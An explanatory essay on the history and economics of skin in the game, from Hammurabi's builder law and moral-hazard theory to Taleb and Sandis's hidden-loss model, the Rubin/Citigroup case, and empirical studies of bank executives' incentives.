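# Skin in the game: the origins of Taleb's principle and the argument of his 2018 book

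## Before Taleb: Hammurabi's builder, the silver rule and the economics of moral hazard

Skin in the game is the principle that anyone whose decisions can harm other people should bear part of that harm. Sharing only in the gains is not enough, because someone who cannot lose has little reason to guard against other people's losses. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, developed the principle in the *Incerto*, his five-book series on uncertainty, from *Fooled by Randomness* (2001) to *Skin in the Game* (2018).

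The idea is several thousand years older than Taleb's books. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013, published in a journal in 2014), Taleb and the philosopher Constantine Sandis trace it to a Babylonian law on house-building. They argue that modern economists, who have their own theory of people who take risks on behalf of others, lost sight of part of what the ancients knew.

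### Hammurabi's builder

Hammurabi, king of Babylon from 1792 to 1750 BC, set up tall basalt stones inscribed with about 275 legal provisions. Sections 229 to 233 deal with builders, and *Exercise Codex Hammurabi*, a set of teaching materials, reprints them in the translation of the Assyriologist Martha Roth. If a house collapses because of a builder's unsound work and kills the householder, the builder is put to death. If it kills the householder's son, the builder's son is put to death. If it kills a slave, the builder hands over a slave of comparable value. He also replaces any property lost in the collapse and rebuilds the house at his own expense. If a wall buckles because he didn't follow the specifications, he repairs it with his own silver.

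Taleb and Sandis cite the first of these provisions and call it "the best risk-management rule ever". They argue that the builder always knows more than the client about a house's weak points and can raise his profit by cutting corners where nobody will look. The foundation is the best place to do this. An inspector helps only a little, because the person hiding a risk has a large advantage over the person looking for it. Penalizing the builder for a collapse can deter even the shortcuts an inspector would miss, because the penalty depends on the result and no outsider needs to know where the weakness lies.

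The provision about the son fits this reading less well. Fear for his son might well make a builder careful, but the son did not build the house, and the rule looks more like an exchange of losses between two households than a way to make the decision-maker bear the consequences.

It is also doubtful that Babylonian judges applied the laws as written. Roth (1995), in *Mesopotamian Legal Traditions and the Laws of Hammurabi*, treats the inscription as a royal monument as much as a legal text. It was meant for the gods, for subjects who had suffered injustice, and for conquered cities, as a reminder of who ruled them. Scribes then copied it as a school text for more than a thousand years. Howard (2023), in *The 'Law Code' of Hammurabi*, goes further and finds no evidence that these were the working rules of Babylonian society; the script on the stone was archaic, and most people could not have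 read it. Patrick Kiger reports for History.com that the historian Amanda Podany sees no sign in the surviving court records that judges consulted the code.

Other scholars think the laws had more force. The epilogue on the stone invites any wronged man to have the text read aloud to him, and Wells (2024), in *Law in the Ancient Near East*, takes this to mean that people who felt cheated under local custom could appeal to the king's rules. Even so, the death penalty would often have been a starting point for bargaining. Wells notes that the injured side could cancel a punishment or turn it into a payment, and records of criminal trials are rare, perhaps because the parties usually settled in private. The code therefore supports Taleb's claim that the idea is old, but nobody knows whether the law made Babylonian houses any safer.

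Allowing payment in place of an identical injury matters to the principle itself. Taleb and Sandis point to a discussion of the biblical "eye for eye" in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law. Suppose the man who put out someone's eye is already blind. If the rule were literal, he could not be punished and could go on blinding people. The rabbis concluded that the phrase has to mean compensation. For Taleb and Sandis, this removes a difficulty in a society where people do different jobs, because the person who provides a service need not face the same injury as the client, only a loss heavy enough to deter. The maker of a cancer drug does not have to take it while healthy. Damage to reputation can also count, as when a surgeon makes visible mistakes and earns less afterwards.

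### A family of symmetry rules

Taleb and Sandis place the builder's law among five moral rules, all based on some balance between what a person does and what happens to them.

| Rule | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Eye for eye | Match the penalty to the injury | Exodus |
| Love of neighbour | Love your neighbour as yourself | Leviticus |
| Silver rule | Do not do to others what you would not want done to you | Isocrates, Hillel the Elder |
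| Golden rule | Do to others what you would want done to you | Gospel of Matthew |
| Universal law | Act only on a principle you could will everyone to follow | Immanuel Kant |

The silver rule and the golden rule require different conduct. Taleb and Sandis use the example of a kiss. If I would like you to come up and kiss me, the golden rule seems to require me to do the same to you, whether or not you want it. It makes my tastes a reason to act on you, whereas the silver rule only forbids certain actions. The silver rule also fits the builder's case more closely, because he owes his client no kindness but must not sell a house whose risks he would refuse to bear himself.

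The silver rule also has a gap, since it lets a man kiss strangers if he would enjoy being kissed by them. Taleb and Sandis concede that every rule on the list is faulty as worded, but they keep the objection to one-sided arrangements that the rules share. They offer skin in the game as a constraint that applies whichever moral theory is right: we should be suspicious of anyone who uses a theory to justify keeping the benefits of a risk while others bear the harm. They call this constraint necessary but allow that it may not be sufficient. In his 2018 book, Taleb is more critical of the last rule in the table and rejects universal rules like Kant's.

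### Moral hazard and the cost of exposure

Economists came to the same problem through insurance. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else pays for the losses. Kenneth Arrow's *Uncertainty and Medical Care* (1963) gives a classic account. Insurance works best when the insured person has no control over the event, but in practice some control always remains. A fire may be mostly bad luck, but carelessness makes it more likely, and arson is the extreme case. A patient's bill depends on the illness, the choice of doctor and how readily the patient uses medical services, so widespread insurance raises the demand for care. One partial remedy is coinsurance, which gives patients a little skin in the game by having them pay a fraction of each bill.

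Although insurance can make people less careful, Arrow thought the case for it "overwhelming", because a cautious person gains a good deal by swapping an uncertain loss for a fixed premium, while an insurer that pools many independent risks gives up very little. Later theory is largely about how to balance this benefit against the loss of care.

In that theory, an agent, such as a doctor or chief executive, makes decisions on behalf of a principal, such as a patient or shareholder. The economist Bengt Holmström (2016) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that Stephen Ross asked in a 1973 paper on agency when the two would rank risky prospects in the same way if they shared the risk optimally. They can do so only if their attitudes to risk make a proportional (linear) split the best one.

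Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) deals with the harder case in which the agent dislikes effort and the principal cannot see it. One of its examples is a repairman whose care determines how long a machine will run, on average, before it breaks. The owner earns one unit of money per unit of running time. Each extra unit of money is worth less to the repairman than the one before, which makes him cautious about risk.

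If the owner can see the effort, the best contract pays the repairman a flat 1/4 if his effort is 1, and the owner carries all the risk. If the owner can see only how long the machine runs, the repairman would make no effort for a flat fee, so his pay has to depend on that time. In Holmström's solution he gets 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, 1/4 if it lasts half a unit of time and 9/16 if it lasts a full unit. His effort falls to 1/2, and the combined welfare of the two, on Holmström's measure, drops from 3/4 to 9/16, a loss of a quarter. The repairman now has skin in the game, and some of the risk he bears is due to luck rather than his effort.

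This is the standard result. Risk loaded on a cautious agent has a price, which the principal ends up paying through higher wages or weaker effort, so the best contract usually leaves the agent with some of the risk and the principal with the rest. In the version with two levels of effort, Holmström writes the best payment s for a result x as

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

Here u′ is the value to the agent of one more unit of money, which falls as pay rises, so a larger right-hand side means higher pay. The constant λ sets the basic wage, and μ sets the weight of the incentive problem. The fraction compares how likely the result x is under low effort and under high effort, so pay depends on what the result indicates about the agent's effort. When x is more likely under low effort, the bracket is negative and the agent earns less than the flat wage.

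The cost of exposure disappears in three cases. If there is no uncertainty, the result reveals the agent's effort exactly. If the agent does not mind risk, the principal can in effect rent him the business for a fixed fee and let him take every gain and loss, which is full skin in the game. If some bad results can happen only when the agent has slacked, a severe penalty for them puts no risk on a careful agent, because he will never face it.

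Hammurabi's law comes close to that last exception. It condemns the builder whose work was unsound and whose house then fell. The penalty, however severe, does not harm honest builders if sound houses never fall. But if floods destroy sound houses too, and nobody can tell from the rubble whether the foundations were sound, honest builders risk death through bad luck and will charge for that risk or leave the trade. Any evidence from the ruins about the builder's work would help. Holmström proved that any signal that adds information about the agent's conduct, however noisy, can make both sides better off if it costs nothing to obtain. In his example, a repairman earns more when the part that failed turns out not to have been in his care.

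The same logic counts against the code's scale of penalties. Holmström showed that if precautions affect only the chance of an accident and not its size, and the insurer is risk-neutral, the insured should pay a fixed deductible and no more. If a builder's care affects only whether the house falls, then who was inside is no evidence of how carefully he built it, and on incentive grounds his penalty should not depend on it.

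None of this contradicts Taleb and Sandis outright, since they ask only that the decision-maker be exposed to "some damage". They dispute the economists' assumptions.

### Hidden losses and the filter

In Holmström's basic model, both sides agree on the probabilities. The principal cannot see the agent's effort, but she knows how likely each result is under high and low effort, and the payment formula depends on that knowledge. Taleb and Sandis deny that she has this knowledge where it matters most. In many domains, including finance, a few extreme events account for most of the total effect, and the largest loss in a long record can be of the same order as the sum of everything else. Averages from past data then stabilize very slowly or not at all, and an observer can learn almost nothing from a short record without a disaster. Models do not solve this problem, because small errors in their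 parameters can change an estimated probability from one in a million to one in 50. Both sides may be unable to quantify the risk of disaster, but the agent knows which disasters would leave him unharmed.

That knowledge is dangerous when combined with an asymmetric payoff, in which a person's possible gain and possible loss from the same event differ greatly in size. A manager who collects a bonus in good years and returns nothing in bad ones has such a payoff. He does best with a strategy that earns small, steady profits but exposes somebody else to a rare, enormous loss, and his record looks like skill until that loss occurs. Taleb and Sandis give a formal model of this.

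Economists had given some thought to delay. Taleb and Sandis grant that Holmström's 1979 paper came close, and Holmström concludes from his theory that pay should depend on information that arrives late. He calls it "clearly unsound" that executives in the 1990s could sell their stock options so quickly. But deferring pay for five years gives little protection against a loss that comes once in thirty years.

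The other omission is the filtering effect of losses. Economists treat a penalty as a deterrent, something the agent foresees and tries to avoid. Taleb and Sandis add that losses also remove bad risk-takers from the system, whether or not they foresaw the danger. Bad drivers share the danger they create, so their own accidents eventually take them off the road. A forecaster who bets his own money on poor forecasts goes bankrupt, while one who only publishes them can continue for decades. Deterrence works on cheats who know what they are hiding, whereas filtering also removes people who sincerely misjudge risks, though only after they have done some damage.

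When a fine replaces the literal penalty, it can deter builders without removing the incompetent ones. A builder who never saw the danger won't be deterred, and even a fine large enough to frighten others may leave him in business to build another house.

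## 2001 to 2014: the Rubin case and the model of hidden losses

Taleb was writing about hidden losses as a trader's problem more than a decade before he and Sandis connected them with Hammurabi. *Fooled by Randomness* (2001) gives the example of a bet that wins 99 times in 100 and otherwise takes all the gambler's savings. A gambler who has won it 50 times in a row may see this as proof of skill, although about six in ten people who made the bet 50 times would win every time by luck.

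Traders who sell options are in a similar position. Taleb repeats a saying that they "eat like chickens and go to the bathroom like elephants". For a small fee, the seller promises to cover someone else's loss if a market moves a long way. In most months the market doesn't move that far and he keeps the fee, but a crash can cost him many years of fees within days.

In January 2003 the economist John Kay, writing in the *Financial Times*, gave the name "Taleb distribution" to this pattern of frequent small gains and a rare huge loss, as Taleb and Sandis note. Kay compared it to dangerous driving. Tailgating saves a little time on almost every trip but occasionally ends in a serious crash.

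It is hard to tell from experience whether such a bet is worth taking. A bet that gains $1 with a 99.9% chance and loses $500 otherwise earns about 50 cents on average. If the chance of loss is 0.3% instead of 0.1%, it loses about 50 cents on average. Over 250 bets, roughly one for each trading day in a year, the first bet has no losses 78% of the time and the second 47% of the time, so a year without a loss is weak evidence that the bet is worth taking.

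The pattern is not wrong in itself. A company that insures houses against hurricanes has the same payoff, and its business is sound if its premiums and reserves are large enough. The problem arises when one person collects the gains and someone else bears the losses. Taleb made this complaint about hedge funds in 2004, saying that managers collect fees every year but don't repay them when a disaster comes, every four or five years.

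### Robert Rubin at Citigroup

Taleb's best-known example is Robert Rubin, who had led the investment bank Goldman Sachs and served as US Treasury Secretary before he joined Citigroup in 1999. Rubin chaired the executive committee of Citigroup's board and advised its senior managers. Taleb puts his pay there at more than $120 million, which is close to press figures. Gandel (2016), in *Robert Rubin Was Targeted for DOJ Investigation by Financial Crisis Commission*, cites a calculation of $126 million over nearly ten years, while American Banker's *Rubin Resigning from Citi After Tumultuous Term* gives $115 million, excluding stock options. He took less towards the end. According to Fortune's *Bob Rubin waning pay waning clout* (2008), he turned down a retention award in January 2008, which apparently left him with a salary of $1 million.

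By then Citigroup had built up a large exposure to subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with poor credit. It held much of this exposure through collateralized debt obligations, securities that combine slices of many debts. Salon's *Rubin says he learned late of Citi's risky bets* (2010) reports that losses on some of these securities came to nearly $30 billion.

*Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), an audit by the special inspector general for the government's rescue fund (SIGTARP), is the fullest account of what followed. The US Treasury put $25 billion into Citigroup in October 2008. This did not calm the bank's lenders, and over the weekend of November 21 to 23 Citigroup asked the government to guarantee all of a $306 billion pool of assets. The bank had deliberately included assets with tail risk, which were unlikely to lose money but would lose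 most or all of their value if they did.

The government refused and made its own offer. Citigroup would bear the first $37 billion of losses on the pool, a figure that later rose to $39.5 billion, and 10% of anything beyond that. The Treasury and the federal deposit insurer would cover most of the next layer, up to $15 billion between them, and a Federal Reserve loan of up to $220 billion would back the rest. Citigroup paid for the guarantee with about $7 billion in preferred shares. The Treasury invested another $20 billion in preferred shares paying 8% a year. The joint announcement published by the Federal Reserve (2008) also set tighter limits on the bank's executive pay.

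Taxpayers did not lose money, but they carried the risk of losing up to $235 billion on the guaranteed pool. The Federal Reserve never had to lend under the guarantee, which the parties ended in December 2009, and the government made more than $12 billion on its whole investment in the bank. Citigroup's shareholders fared worse, since the government became the largest single owner of its common stock. Calling the rescue costless because it made a profit repeats the mistake of judging an option seller by his good years. SIGTARP warned that the final cost would remain unknown until the next crisis, because the rescue had encouraged moral hazard by "insulating risk takers from the consequences of failure".

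Rubin defended himself on April 8, 2010 before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had created to find the causes of the crisis. In the extracts in PBS's *Ex-Citigroup Chiefs Express Regret for Role in Financial Crisis*, he argued that almost everyone in finance, himself included, had missed the danger, and said, "We all bear responsibility for not recognizing this, and I deeply regret that." He described the executive committee as an administrative body that met rarely and took no real part in decisions. His prepared statement, which The Rational Walk's *Robert Rubin* (2010) quotes, adds that his contract gave him "no management of personnel or operations". Two years earlier, he had spoken of a "perfect storm" in a newspaper interview and said "I don't feel responsible", given the facts as he had known them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Corporation Member in the Hot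 Seat* (2008).

The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, replied that a committee chairman paid $15 million a year could be expected to lead. The vice chairman, Bill Thomas, was struck that nobody at the bank had paid back any money.

If Rubin had no say in the bank's decisions, as he says, he is an imperfect example of Taleb's argument, in which the agent chooses a risky strategy for the sake of his pay. Gandel writes, however, that Rubin "reportedly blessed" Citigroup's greater risk-taking in the mid-2000s. In either case, he kept the rewards of a senior position at a bank that needed rescuing, and Taleb objects to this asymmetry.

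Taleb later called the arrangement the Bob Rubin trade. The label describes an incentive and is not evidence of Rubin's intentions. The commission did look into possible wrongdoing in a separate matter, Citigroup's statements about its subprime exposure. In October 2007 Citigroup executives told analysts that the bank had $13 billion of subprime exposure, when the true figure was $55 billion. The commission's staff believed that Rubin and the chief executive, Charles Prince, already knew the higher number. In September 2010 the commissioners present voted 6–0 to refer the matter to the Justice Department, though their lawyer told them this was "not a recommendation for prosecution". The government never brought a case against Rubin.

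There is also evidence that the bank made an honest mistake. In its final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that Citigroup and other large dealers had believed their own models and kept the slices of debt that they thought safest. Taleb and Sandis distinguish "crooks of randomness" from people who are merely fooled by it, but the payoff is the same for both.

### Antifragile and the transfer of fragility

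In *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb made what he called the "Robert Rubin problem" part of a more general charge that some people make themselves antifragile by making others fragile. Something is fragile if disorder harms it, as a knock harms a wine glass, and antifragile if it gains from disorder.

A bonus can reward a manager for taking larger risks while the owners bear the losses. Suppose a manager receives 20% of any profit and pays nothing towards a loss. If his firm has an even chance of gaining or losing $10 million, he expects $1 million. If he raises the stakes to $100 million either way, he expects $10 million. The firm's average result before his bonus is zero in both cases, but the second gamble is far more likely to bankrupt it. Mathematicians call such a payoff convex. Taleb and Sandis call the advantage it brings "optionality", since the holder of an option also profits from large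 movements in one direction without losing as much from large movements in the other.

Taleb and Sandis accuse bankers, politicians, bureaucrats, economists and consultants, among others, of exposing people to great risks while accepting responsibility only if no harm results. They write that when harm results, such people plead bad luck or claim to have acted on the best information at the time, which is close to what Rubin told the commission.

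As evidence about corporate managers, they estimate that between 2000 and 2010 investors in US stocks ended up as much as $2 trillion worse off than if they had held cash or Treasury bills, while managers received more than $400 billion. This suggests that managers' pay did not closely follow shareholders' returns. But much of the loss comes from starting the count in 2000, near the top of a stock market boom, and the totals don't show how much of it managers caused.

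The charge against forecasters rests on a different argument, because most forecasters don't receive a share of anyone's profits. Taleb objects that people take more risk after hearing a forecast, while a forecaster with nothing at stake has a reason to prefer easy predictions. Someone who predicts every January that there will be no financial crisis may be right 19 years out of 20 and have an excellent reputation, even if the one crisis he misses does more harm than all his correct forecasts did good. Taleb and Sandis would rather ask forecasters what they hold in their own portfolios. A trader with his own money at stake can be wrong most of the time and still make money if his few wins are large enough.

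### The model

Taleb and Sandis gave the charge a mathematical form in their 2014 paper. In the simplest version, an agent invests a client's money over a series of periods, each of which brings a gain or a loss. The chances are the same in every period, regardless of what happened before. The agent receives a share g of every gain. He pays nothing towards a loss, but the client dismisses him at the first one. She cannot see the risks he takes and judges him by his record alone. He cares only about his own average pay.

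Let F be the chance of a gain and E the average size of a gain. The chance of exactly k gains followed by a loss is Fᵏ(1 − F), which makes the average number of gains before the first loss F/(1 − F). Over a long career the agent's expected pay is therefore about

g × E × F/(1 − F).

The agent's pay does not depend on the size of a loss. He can therefore earn more by making losses rarer, even if each one becomes so large that the client loses money on average. Two hypothetical strategies show how much their interests can differ when the agent's share is 20%.

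| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of gaining 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Size of the loss otherwise | 1 | 19 |
| Average result per period, before fees | +0.2 | −1 |
| Average number of gains before the first loss | 1.5 | 9 |
| Agent's expected pay | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Strategy A makes money for the client and strategy B loses it, yet the agent expects to earn six times as much from B. He would still expect to earn 1.8 from B if its occasional loss were 1,900 instead of 19.

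The client makes the problem worse by relying on the agent's record. An agent using B has a 35% chance of starting with ten gains in a row, compared with 0.6% for an agent using A. A client who insists on a record with no losses will therefore mostly hire agents who use B.

Taleb and Sandis point out that this is a general feature of payoffs with a rare large loss, because most results are better than the true average. In B, nine periods out of ten are better than average. When losses follow the extreme pattern behind the "80/20 rule", in which a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total, more than 90% of results are better than average.

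### How much of the loss must the agent bear?

Taleb and Sandis do not calculate how large a penalty would change the agent's choice. Adding a penalty to their formula is simple, but the steps that follow extend their model and are not in the paper.

If the agent must pay a share h of the loss that ends his career, he now expects 0.3 − h from A and 1.8 − 19h from B. These are equal when 18h = 1.5, or h is about 8.3%. Above that share, he does better with A. If he pays the same 20% of the loss as he takes of the gains, he expects to gain 0.1 from A and lose 2 from B.

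So his share of the losses need not equal his share of the gains, which fits Taleb and Sandis's modest demand for "some damage". The share of the loss he must bear also falls as the hidden loss grows. If B's loss were 199, bearing less than 1% of it would be enough to make A more attractive to him.

But this assumes that the agent can pay. Suppose he owes 20% of the final loss but never has to return more than he has already earned. His share of B's loss would be 3.8, which takes 19 good periods to earn, and most careers under B end long before that. In those cases he returns all his earnings and the client absorbs the rest. His expected pay is then about 0.18 from A and 0.24 from B, so B is again the better choice for him.

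Recovering past bonuses, the remedy whose absence struck Thomas at the Citigroup hearing, would therefore not be enough in this example. The agent has to be able to finish poorer than he started. Taleb and Sandis reach the same conclusion about fund managers, who in their view have too little skin in the game unless they have enough of their own money in their funds that a disaster would leave them with a net loss. In a large bank, even that loss may be small compared with the damage. Rubin's $126 million is about 0.4% of the nearly $30 billion that Citigroup lost on its debt securities.

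### Growing stakes

So far the agent has managed the same amount of money in every period, but in practice a good record attracts more money and promotion. Taleb and Sandis represent this by letting the stake grow at a rate r, so that after i periods it has been multiplied by e^(ri), where e is about 2.718. For several values of F, they calculate the number that replaces F/(1 − F) in the pay formula. The table below compares their results for the lowest and highest values of F with corrected results.

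| Growth rate r | F = 0.6, published | F = 0.6, corrected | F = 0.9, published | F = 0.9, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.47 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.57 | 2.0 | 19.59 | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.93 | 2.7 | 86.53 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 11.09 | 4.2 | 445.59 | 272 |

The published values fit a career of at most 20 periods, and even then they are slightly wrong. The calculation leaves out agents who get through all 20 periods without a loss, which is one reason the published value for F = 0.9 without growth is 5.47, while the formula for an unlimited career gives 9. It also values every gain at the final stake, although earlier stakes were smaller. After both errors are corrected, growth still raises expected pay much more for agents who rarely lose. Growth at a rate of 0.3 multiplies expected pay by about 34 for an agent who gains in nine periods out of ten, and by just under three for one who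 gains in six.

If the client's stake grows over time, the loss arrives when the stake is largest. Suppose strategy B brings nine gains and then a loss. With a constant stake, she gains 9 and then loses 19. If the stake grows at a rate of 0.2, her gains add up to about 28 and her loss is about 140. Growth increases her loss much more than her gains, though the chances in each period stay the same.

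Taleb and Sandis give IndyMac, which failed in the subprime crisis, as a real example of a firm whose risks kept growing as long as no losses appeared. They were equally wary of a May 2013 news report that JPMorgan, like Bank of America, had a perfect trading record for the quarter. They argue that banks earn steadily for years and then lose all their accumulated profits in a short episode. They put the banks' 2008 losses at about $4.7 trillion before government bailouts.

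### What the result depends on

Much of B's advantage comes from the assumption that the client dismisses the agent at the first loss, however small. An agent who uses A therefore loses his job after one or two gains on average, even though his strategy is good. If the client forgave losses of 1 and dismissed him only for a loss of 19, the agent would earn an average of 0.12 per period with A for as long as he stayed. Over any career of ten periods or more, he would then earn more with A than with B, even if he bore none of the losses. Impatient clients are part of the problem, and forgiving small losses is a partial remedy. The more general version of the model allows for this by letting the agent keep his job until his total result falls below a set floor.

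The assumption that periods are independent is also doubtful. In a credit boom, lenders may take on more risk as their profits continue, so the chance of a loss can rise while their record improves. A loss may also hit many firms at once, as mortgage losses did in 2007 and 2008, in which case dismissal is a weaker threat. Taleb and Sandis note that fund managers tend to cluster in similar investments so that a loss will look like an "industry event". A manager who expects to keep his job in that case has even less reason to avoid strategy B.

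Finally, a client who could see the agent's positions would not have to rely on the agent's record. As Holmström showed, any extra information about the agent's conduct can improve the contract, and a client who learned that B could lose 19 in a single period would have good reason to refuse B. The model is therefore most relevant where outsiders cannot check the risks. Investors in Citigroup were in roughly this position in October 2007, when the bank's executives told analysts about less than a quarter of its subprime exposure.

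## The 2018 book: fairness, incentives and the removal of bad risk-takers

In *Skin in the Game* (2018), Taleb extends his rule from finance to politics, commerce, science and everyday life. He defends it on four grounds, and evidence against one does not necessarily weaken the others.

The simplest argument is fairness. Anyone who exposes other people to harm owes it to them to share that harm, whether or not doing so changes his behaviour. The economist Kling, in *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*, describes Taleb's ethics as a "double-negative utilitarianism", which aims to do the least overall harm. On that reading, people should have to share the harm only when this makes somebody safer. Taleb's complaint about Rubin seems to go further, because Rubin's pay would still look unfair even if taking it back had made no bank more careful.

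Taleb also argues from incentives, but he puts more weight on the removal of bad risk-takers. In a passage that Kling quotes, he writes that people learn little from mistakes and "it is the system that learns by selecting those less prone" to them. Flying became safer partly because reckless pilots died in their own crashes. The people who urged the United States into Iraq, by contrast, could go on to recommend intervention in Libya and Syria, because others had suffered for the first mistake. Taleb calls such people "immune decision makers". He predicts that a system with too many of them will eventually blow up and, if it survives, repair itself that way.

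The remaining argument concerns knowledge, and it underlies Taleb's question to forecasters about their portfolios. People can make claims without risking anything, so their word is worth more when they have a stake in being right. Economists have formalized this idea. Leland and Pyle showed in 1977 that an entrepreneur can signal a project's quality by keeping some of its risk, as Furfine (2018) recounts in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*. Investors can believe the signal because keeping the risk is expensive.

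This argument does not support performance pay, since a bonus gives a manager a share of only the good results. Taleb generally prefers lawsuits by injured people to regulation, because large firms learn to work around detailed rules and regulators lose nothing when those rules fail. He accepts regulation where suing is impractical. Even with lawsuits, the state still has to define liability and collect the damages.

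### What a seller owes a buyer

The first chapter is about people who know more than those they deal with. It takes its title from an old saying that those who catch turtles should eat them. Some fishermen found their catch inedible and offered it to the god Mercury, who made them eat it themselves. Taleb applies the story to advice that benefits the adviser and can hurt only the person who takes it. He recalls salesmen at investment banks who unloaded on clients the securities their bank wanted to get rid of.

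Taleb then takes up a case from Cicero. A merchant brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, knowing that more ships are on the way, and can sell at famine prices if he keeps quiet. The Stoic philosopher Diogenes of Babylon held that the merchant need disclose only what the law requires, while his pupil Antipater held that the merchant must tell the buyers everything. Taleb sides with Antipater and finds a similar standard in the Islamic law of *gharar*, a term that covers both uncertainty and deception. On his reading, neither party to a sale should be certain of an outcome when the other is not.

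Once the merchant has sold his grain, a fall in the price can't hurt him, so the buyers, who now bear the risk alone, need him to tell them what he knows. But Diogenes has a better case than Taleb allows. A merchant who must always share what he has learned earns nothing by learning it, and if nobody finds out where grain is scarce, the next famine may last longer. The argument is weaker when the seller hides a defect, since a buyer who can't trust the goods may not buy at all.

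Taleb limits the duty. He tells of Rav Safra, a Babylonian rabbi and trader who was praying when a customer made him an offer. The customer took his silence for a refusal and raised the offer, but Rav Safra insisted on selling at the first price, which he had already decided to accept. Taleb thinks strict fairness of this kind works within groups, such as a trader's own community, and weakens as they grow. He draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that managed shared pastures and fisheries without selling them off or handing them to the state. Such arrangements depend on people who can watch one another and exclude cheats. Taleb concludes that a person can reasonably be a socialist within the family and a libertarian about national government.

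This led him to break with Kant, whose universal law he and Sandis had treated as support for the principle in 2014. He now argues that universal rules are attractive on paper but disastrous in practice, because people live in particular places and a rule that suits a village may fail in an empire.

The change creates a difficulty, because the rule that nobody should harm others without sharing the harm looks universal and matters most between strangers. Neighbours can keep one another honest through gossip and exclusion, but the taxpayers who backed Citigroup belonged to no group that could have shunned its directors. Taleb can consistently say that the obligation to be generous weakens with distance while the duty not to harm people stays the same, but then at least one of his rules holds for everyone.

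### Bankers with something to lose

If exposure to losses makes people careful, banks whose chiefs had the most to lose should have done best in the 2008 crisis. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2010), Fahlenbrach and Stulz tested this on 95 large American banks. They calculated how many dollars each chief executive stood to gain or lose at the end of 2006 from a 1% move in the bank's share price. They then compared this with the bank's stock return from July 2007 to December 2008, allowing for its size, past returns and other characteristics.

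The median chief executive held shares and options worth about eight times a year's pay, and James Cayne of Bear Stearns held more than $1 billion. Yet banks whose chiefs had more money at stake did worse. An increase of one standard deviation in the chief's dollar exposure, or a stake about 4.7 times as large, was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured exposure as a percentage of the bank's shares instead, they found no significant relation with returns. Cash bonuses and stock options, which are often blamed for poor results, did not predict worse returns once they allowed for other differences between the banks.

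The chief executives do not seem to have foreseen the crisis. More than three quarters of them reported selling no shares during it, and a search for several common kinds of hedging contract found none. Their losses on shares averaged $31.5 million, with a median of $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that the executives took risks that looked profitable for their shareholders but turned out badly.

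This is a problem for the claim about knowledge as well as the claim about incentives. An investor who had asked what was in the bankers' portfolios would have found fortunes in bank shares at both Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. A person's stake is evidence that he believes what he says, but he can be sincere and wrong. Large stakes may even select for overconfidence, since someone who doubted the bank's strategy would be less willing to keep so much money in it. Taleb and Sandis had allowed for this in 2014 by calling exposure necessary but perhaps not sufficient. That answer protects the principle but weakens it, because a bank whose chief is exposed may still be unsafe.

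A better defence is that shares are the wrong kind of exposure. A bank's shareholders collect all the profit from a risky strategy, but they can lose no more than their investment, and depositors, lenders or taxpayers bear any further losses. A chief executive with a large shareholding is in the same position. The average loss of $31.5 million was only about half the value of the chief executives' shares, and they had already taken cash from bonuses and share sales in earlier years, so many were probably still rich.

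Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) come closer to testing Taleb's idea in *For Richer, for Poorer*, a study of New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when managers could lose their own household wealth if their bank failed. New laws let married women keep their property separate from their husbands', so the husbands' creditors could not take it. Bankers who married after such a law therefore had less to lose than those who had married before it.

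Banks run by these better-protected men borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to recognize losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. In the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878, they lost more capital and deposits. The effects were strongest where the law had reduced a banker's liability the most, which makes it harder to attribute them to some other difference between recently married men and the rest.

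The shares that bankers held in 2008 added to their possible gains as well as their possible losses, while the marriage laws changed only how much a banker could lose. The threat of loss seems to have deterred bankers when it came without the chance of a larger gain. But the New England bankers also ran small local banks, whose loans they could judge for themselves. Nobody knows whether the threat of losing his house would have helped the head of Citigroup see the danger in securities that his own models rated as safe.

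### The speed of the filter

When people fail to see a danger, Taleb relies on the filter to remove them afterwards. How well this works depends on how often the danger strikes. If reckless drivers have a 20% chance each year of a crash that takes them off the road, only about 11% are still driving after ten years. The filter is much slower for rare dangers. If half the lenders in a market have a 1% yearly risk of failure and the other half have a 0.1% risk, about 74% of the riskier lenders are still in business after 30 years, and their share of the market's surviving lenders has fallen only from 50% to 43%.

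The removal of bad risk-takers is slowest with tail risk, the problem that led Taleb to the principle. In *Skin in the Game* he prefers evidence from very long periods, arguing that an idea which has lasted for centuries has probably met most of the things that could destroy it. A career in banking is too short to test a risk-taker that thoroughly.

A rare disaster can also hit so many firms at once that governments won't let failure remove the bad risk-takers. Of the 95 banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample, 12 had sold themselves to other firms by the end of 2008 and six had left the stock exchange after bankruptcy or a breach of its rules. Of the 98 banks in the wider sample, 54 received money from the government's rescue fund. Not all of these would have failed without it, but the rescue made it harder to tell prudent banks from imprudent ones. Kling adds that the rescue moved the risk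 to future taxpayers and may have set up a worse crisis.

### Keeping a slice of the loans

Lawmakers have brought "skin in the game" into finance more directly in the market for mortgage securities. A sponsor pools many loans and sells claims on them in slices. The first-loss slice absorbs losses from defaults before any other, so whoever holds it has the strongest reason to check the loans. For loans on commercial property, such as offices and shopping centres, specialist investors traditionally bought this slice. Buyers of the safer slices relied on the specialists' judgment, and according to Furfine, a deal before the crisis was essentially doomed if it could not attract such an investor.

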